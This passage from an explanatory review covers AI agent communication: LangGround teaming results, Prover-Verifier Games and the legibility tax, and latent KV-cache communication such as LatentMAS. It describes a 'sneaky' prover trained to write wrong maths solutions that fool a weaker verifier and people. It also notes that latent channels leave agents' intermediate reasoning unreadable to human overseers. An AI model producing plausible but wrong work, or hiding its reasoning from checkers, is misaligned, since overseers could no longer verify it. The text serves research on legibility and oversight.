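In one game, predators search a grid for prey. When an agent stood at position (0, 3) and saw no prey, the sentence closest to its messages was "moving down from (0, 3)". To test whether the code extended to new situations, Li and colleagues left four prey locations out of training. For these locations, the similarity between the agents' messages and the language models' sentences ranged from 0.78 to 0.82. However, one of the four sample translations put the prey at (1, 0) when it was at (1, 1). The average similarity for that location was 0.81, as high as for a location whose sample was translated correctly, so a high score does not guarantee correct details.

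The method also needs examples for most situations. On a larger map, the similarity in situations without examples was 0.67 when examples covered 75% of all situations, but 0.30 when they covered 50%.

### How well an outsider could join

Li and colleagues then formed teams of two trained agents and one language model that had not trained with them. The table shows the average number of steps to finish, so lower is better. "Autoencoder agents" send compressed versions of what they see, as in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

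| Team | Predators with some vision | Predators that see only their own cell | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGround agents only | 4.3 | 10.9 | 22.0 |
| Language models only | 6.8 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| LangGround agents and a language model | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Autoencoder agents and a language model | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Agents without messages and a language model | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

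The language model could work with the LangGround agents, but these mixed teams were slower than teams made up only of LangGround agents. The LangGround agents had a clear advantage over agents that sent no messages in the second and third tasks. They finished about two steps sooner than the autoencoder agents in the first two tasks and about three steps later in the third. Chance could explain any of these three gaps, because each team played only 24 games per task and the results varied a lot.

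Li and colleagues describe the language model as a stand-in for a human teammate. It was an easy test of whether the agents could communicate with an outsider, because their messages imitate text written by language models. A person in a real rescue might phrase things differently or want different information.

Later methods address parts of this problem. *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* compresses messages into discrete symbols with an autoencoder and aligns those symbols with human concepts, again using text from a language model. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers messages from people to agents. An autoencoder first learns to compress many messages written by a language model, and the agent then learns to act on the compressed messages. This lets the agent respond to wordings absent from its training,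 but here too the language model substitutes for people.

### Convincing a weaker checker

A readable message can still be hard to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model, the *prover*, to solve school maths problems in a way that a weaker model, the *verifier*, could check. The verifier scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, it had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

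The prover plays two roles. The *helpful* prover aims to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the *sneaky* prover aims to write incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples include solutions from both provers in earlier rounds, and the researchers know the right answers.
2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning to convince this verifier, in both roles.

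Both models return to their original weights at the start of each round, so only the verifier's examples carry over.

The sneaky role makes a private code hard to maintain. Suppose the helpful prover starts to use the word "similarly" in correct solutions and the verifier learns to treat it as a sign of correctness. The sneaky prover can then earn reward by using it in wrong solutions. In the next round, the verifier is trained on those solutions and learns to ignore the word, so only features that are hard to fake remain useful.

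This protection depends on the reward. In one version, the prover received a flat penalty for a correct answer in the sneaky role or a wrong one in the helpful role. The two roles quickly developed different styles, which a very small network could tell apart throughout training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of checking the maths. Their preferred reward gave the flat penalty to any solution the verifier scored below average, so a prover first had to convince the verifier. By the last round, the small network could no longer tell the roles apart.

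### What people could check, and what it cost

Kirchner and colleagues had 75 people take the verifier's place, with 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. For comparison, some solutions came from a prover trained only to get the right answer. As training continued, this prover's solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were often right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging solutions from less heavily trained models.

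People checking the helpful prover's solutions became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, the prover solved many more problems than the original model, and people could check its solutions about as well. Training with a machine checker therefore produced text that people could also check, at least for short maths problems with known answers.

The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the prover trained only on correctness, according to Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*.

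The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder to spot. One problem asked how much paint was needed to cover 1,150 square feet if each gallon covered 400. The solution gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 and rounded up to 4 gallons, when the correct result is 2.875, which rounds up to 3. The rest of the working was clear and orderly. In a pilot study, ten people judged sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds, but they worked through the rounds in order over a month, so they may have become tired of the task.

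The difference in size between the prover and the verifier also mattered. When the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and the solutions became repetitive and rambling. When the two were the same size, the prover was good at maths but its solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, but they also say that poorly chosen training settings might explain both results. If equal size does make solutions harder to follow, this matters for teams built from copies of one model, because those teams have no weaker model to check whether messages are readable.

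Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the prover's job. They trained a solver only to find the right answer. A second model, the translator, must then rewrite the solution for the verifier without changing the answer. A sneaky translator again provides misleading examples.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 2, 7 billion parameters) | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
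| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the team lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee note that the comparison with a single prover may exaggerate the team's advantage, because the single prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They did not test the translations on people. The reward also requires only that the translation reach the same answer, so a reader can use it to check the answer but can't rely on it to learn how the solver found it.

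### Passing on vectors instead of words

Other researchers have removed words from the communication between agents. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* that natural language is a poor fit for models that compute with vectors (long lists of numbers), and that converting those vectors into words loses information.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents LatentMAS, a system without this conversion. A language model normally computes a vector, uses it to choose a token, and then reads that token as its next input. A LatentMAS agent instead adjusts the vector with a fixed formula and uses the result directly as its next input, repeating this up to 80 times. A *key-value cache* stores the model's intermediate results for everything it has processed. The agent passes this cache to the next agent,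 which continues from there. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence, and only the solver writes text.

Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS achieved up to 14.6% higher accuracy than single models and teams that communicate in text, across nine benchmarks in maths, science, common sense and programming. It also used 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens and ran 4 to 4.3 times faster. These savings are more consistent than the gains in accuracy. On an easy science test, a LatentMAS team built on a 4-billion-parameter model scored 2.2 points higher than its text-based counterpart, while one built on an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.3 points lower. Both used about 76% fewer tokens.

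LatentMAS involves no training, so its agents, unlike those in the signalling game, have not developed a convention. They are copies of the same model, and their messages are unreadable to people because the cache is in the format the model already uses for its own work. *Beyond tokens* (2026) similarly distinguishes most earlier research, in which small networks learned what to send each other, from the new methods, which reuse what large pretrained models already represent.

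The channel also carries nearly everything the previous agent had, because the cache contains both what that agent read and the results of its own reasoning. In the touch-screen task, copying the whole input failed because a person had to take over one side. Here the designers copy it on purpose, and nobody expects a person to write a cache by hand.

Joint training could still add a private code on top of this. Some related systems already train part of the channel. *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes one that learns to map one model's cache into another's layers. If training also adjusted the models themselves, the team would amount to a single large network. Lazaridou and Baroni made the same point about agents that exchange vectors.

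### What remains open to inspection

A person can still read the original question, each agent's instructions and the final answer, but the planner's proposal and any objection from the critic no longer exist as text. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses the same chain of four agents, and again only the solver writes in words. If the solver gives a wrong answer, it's hard to tell which agent went wrong. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) raises this problem about hidden reasoning in general.

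Researchers can still experiment on the cache. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) questions the common assumption that a passed cache contains information specific to the current problem. It tests this by giving an agent the cache from a different problem. If the agent does just as well, it wasn't using the specific content. Bouchacourt and Baroni did something similar when they replaced photographs with noise. Such a swap can show whether the next agent depends on the message, but a person would still need a translation to know what the planner proposed.
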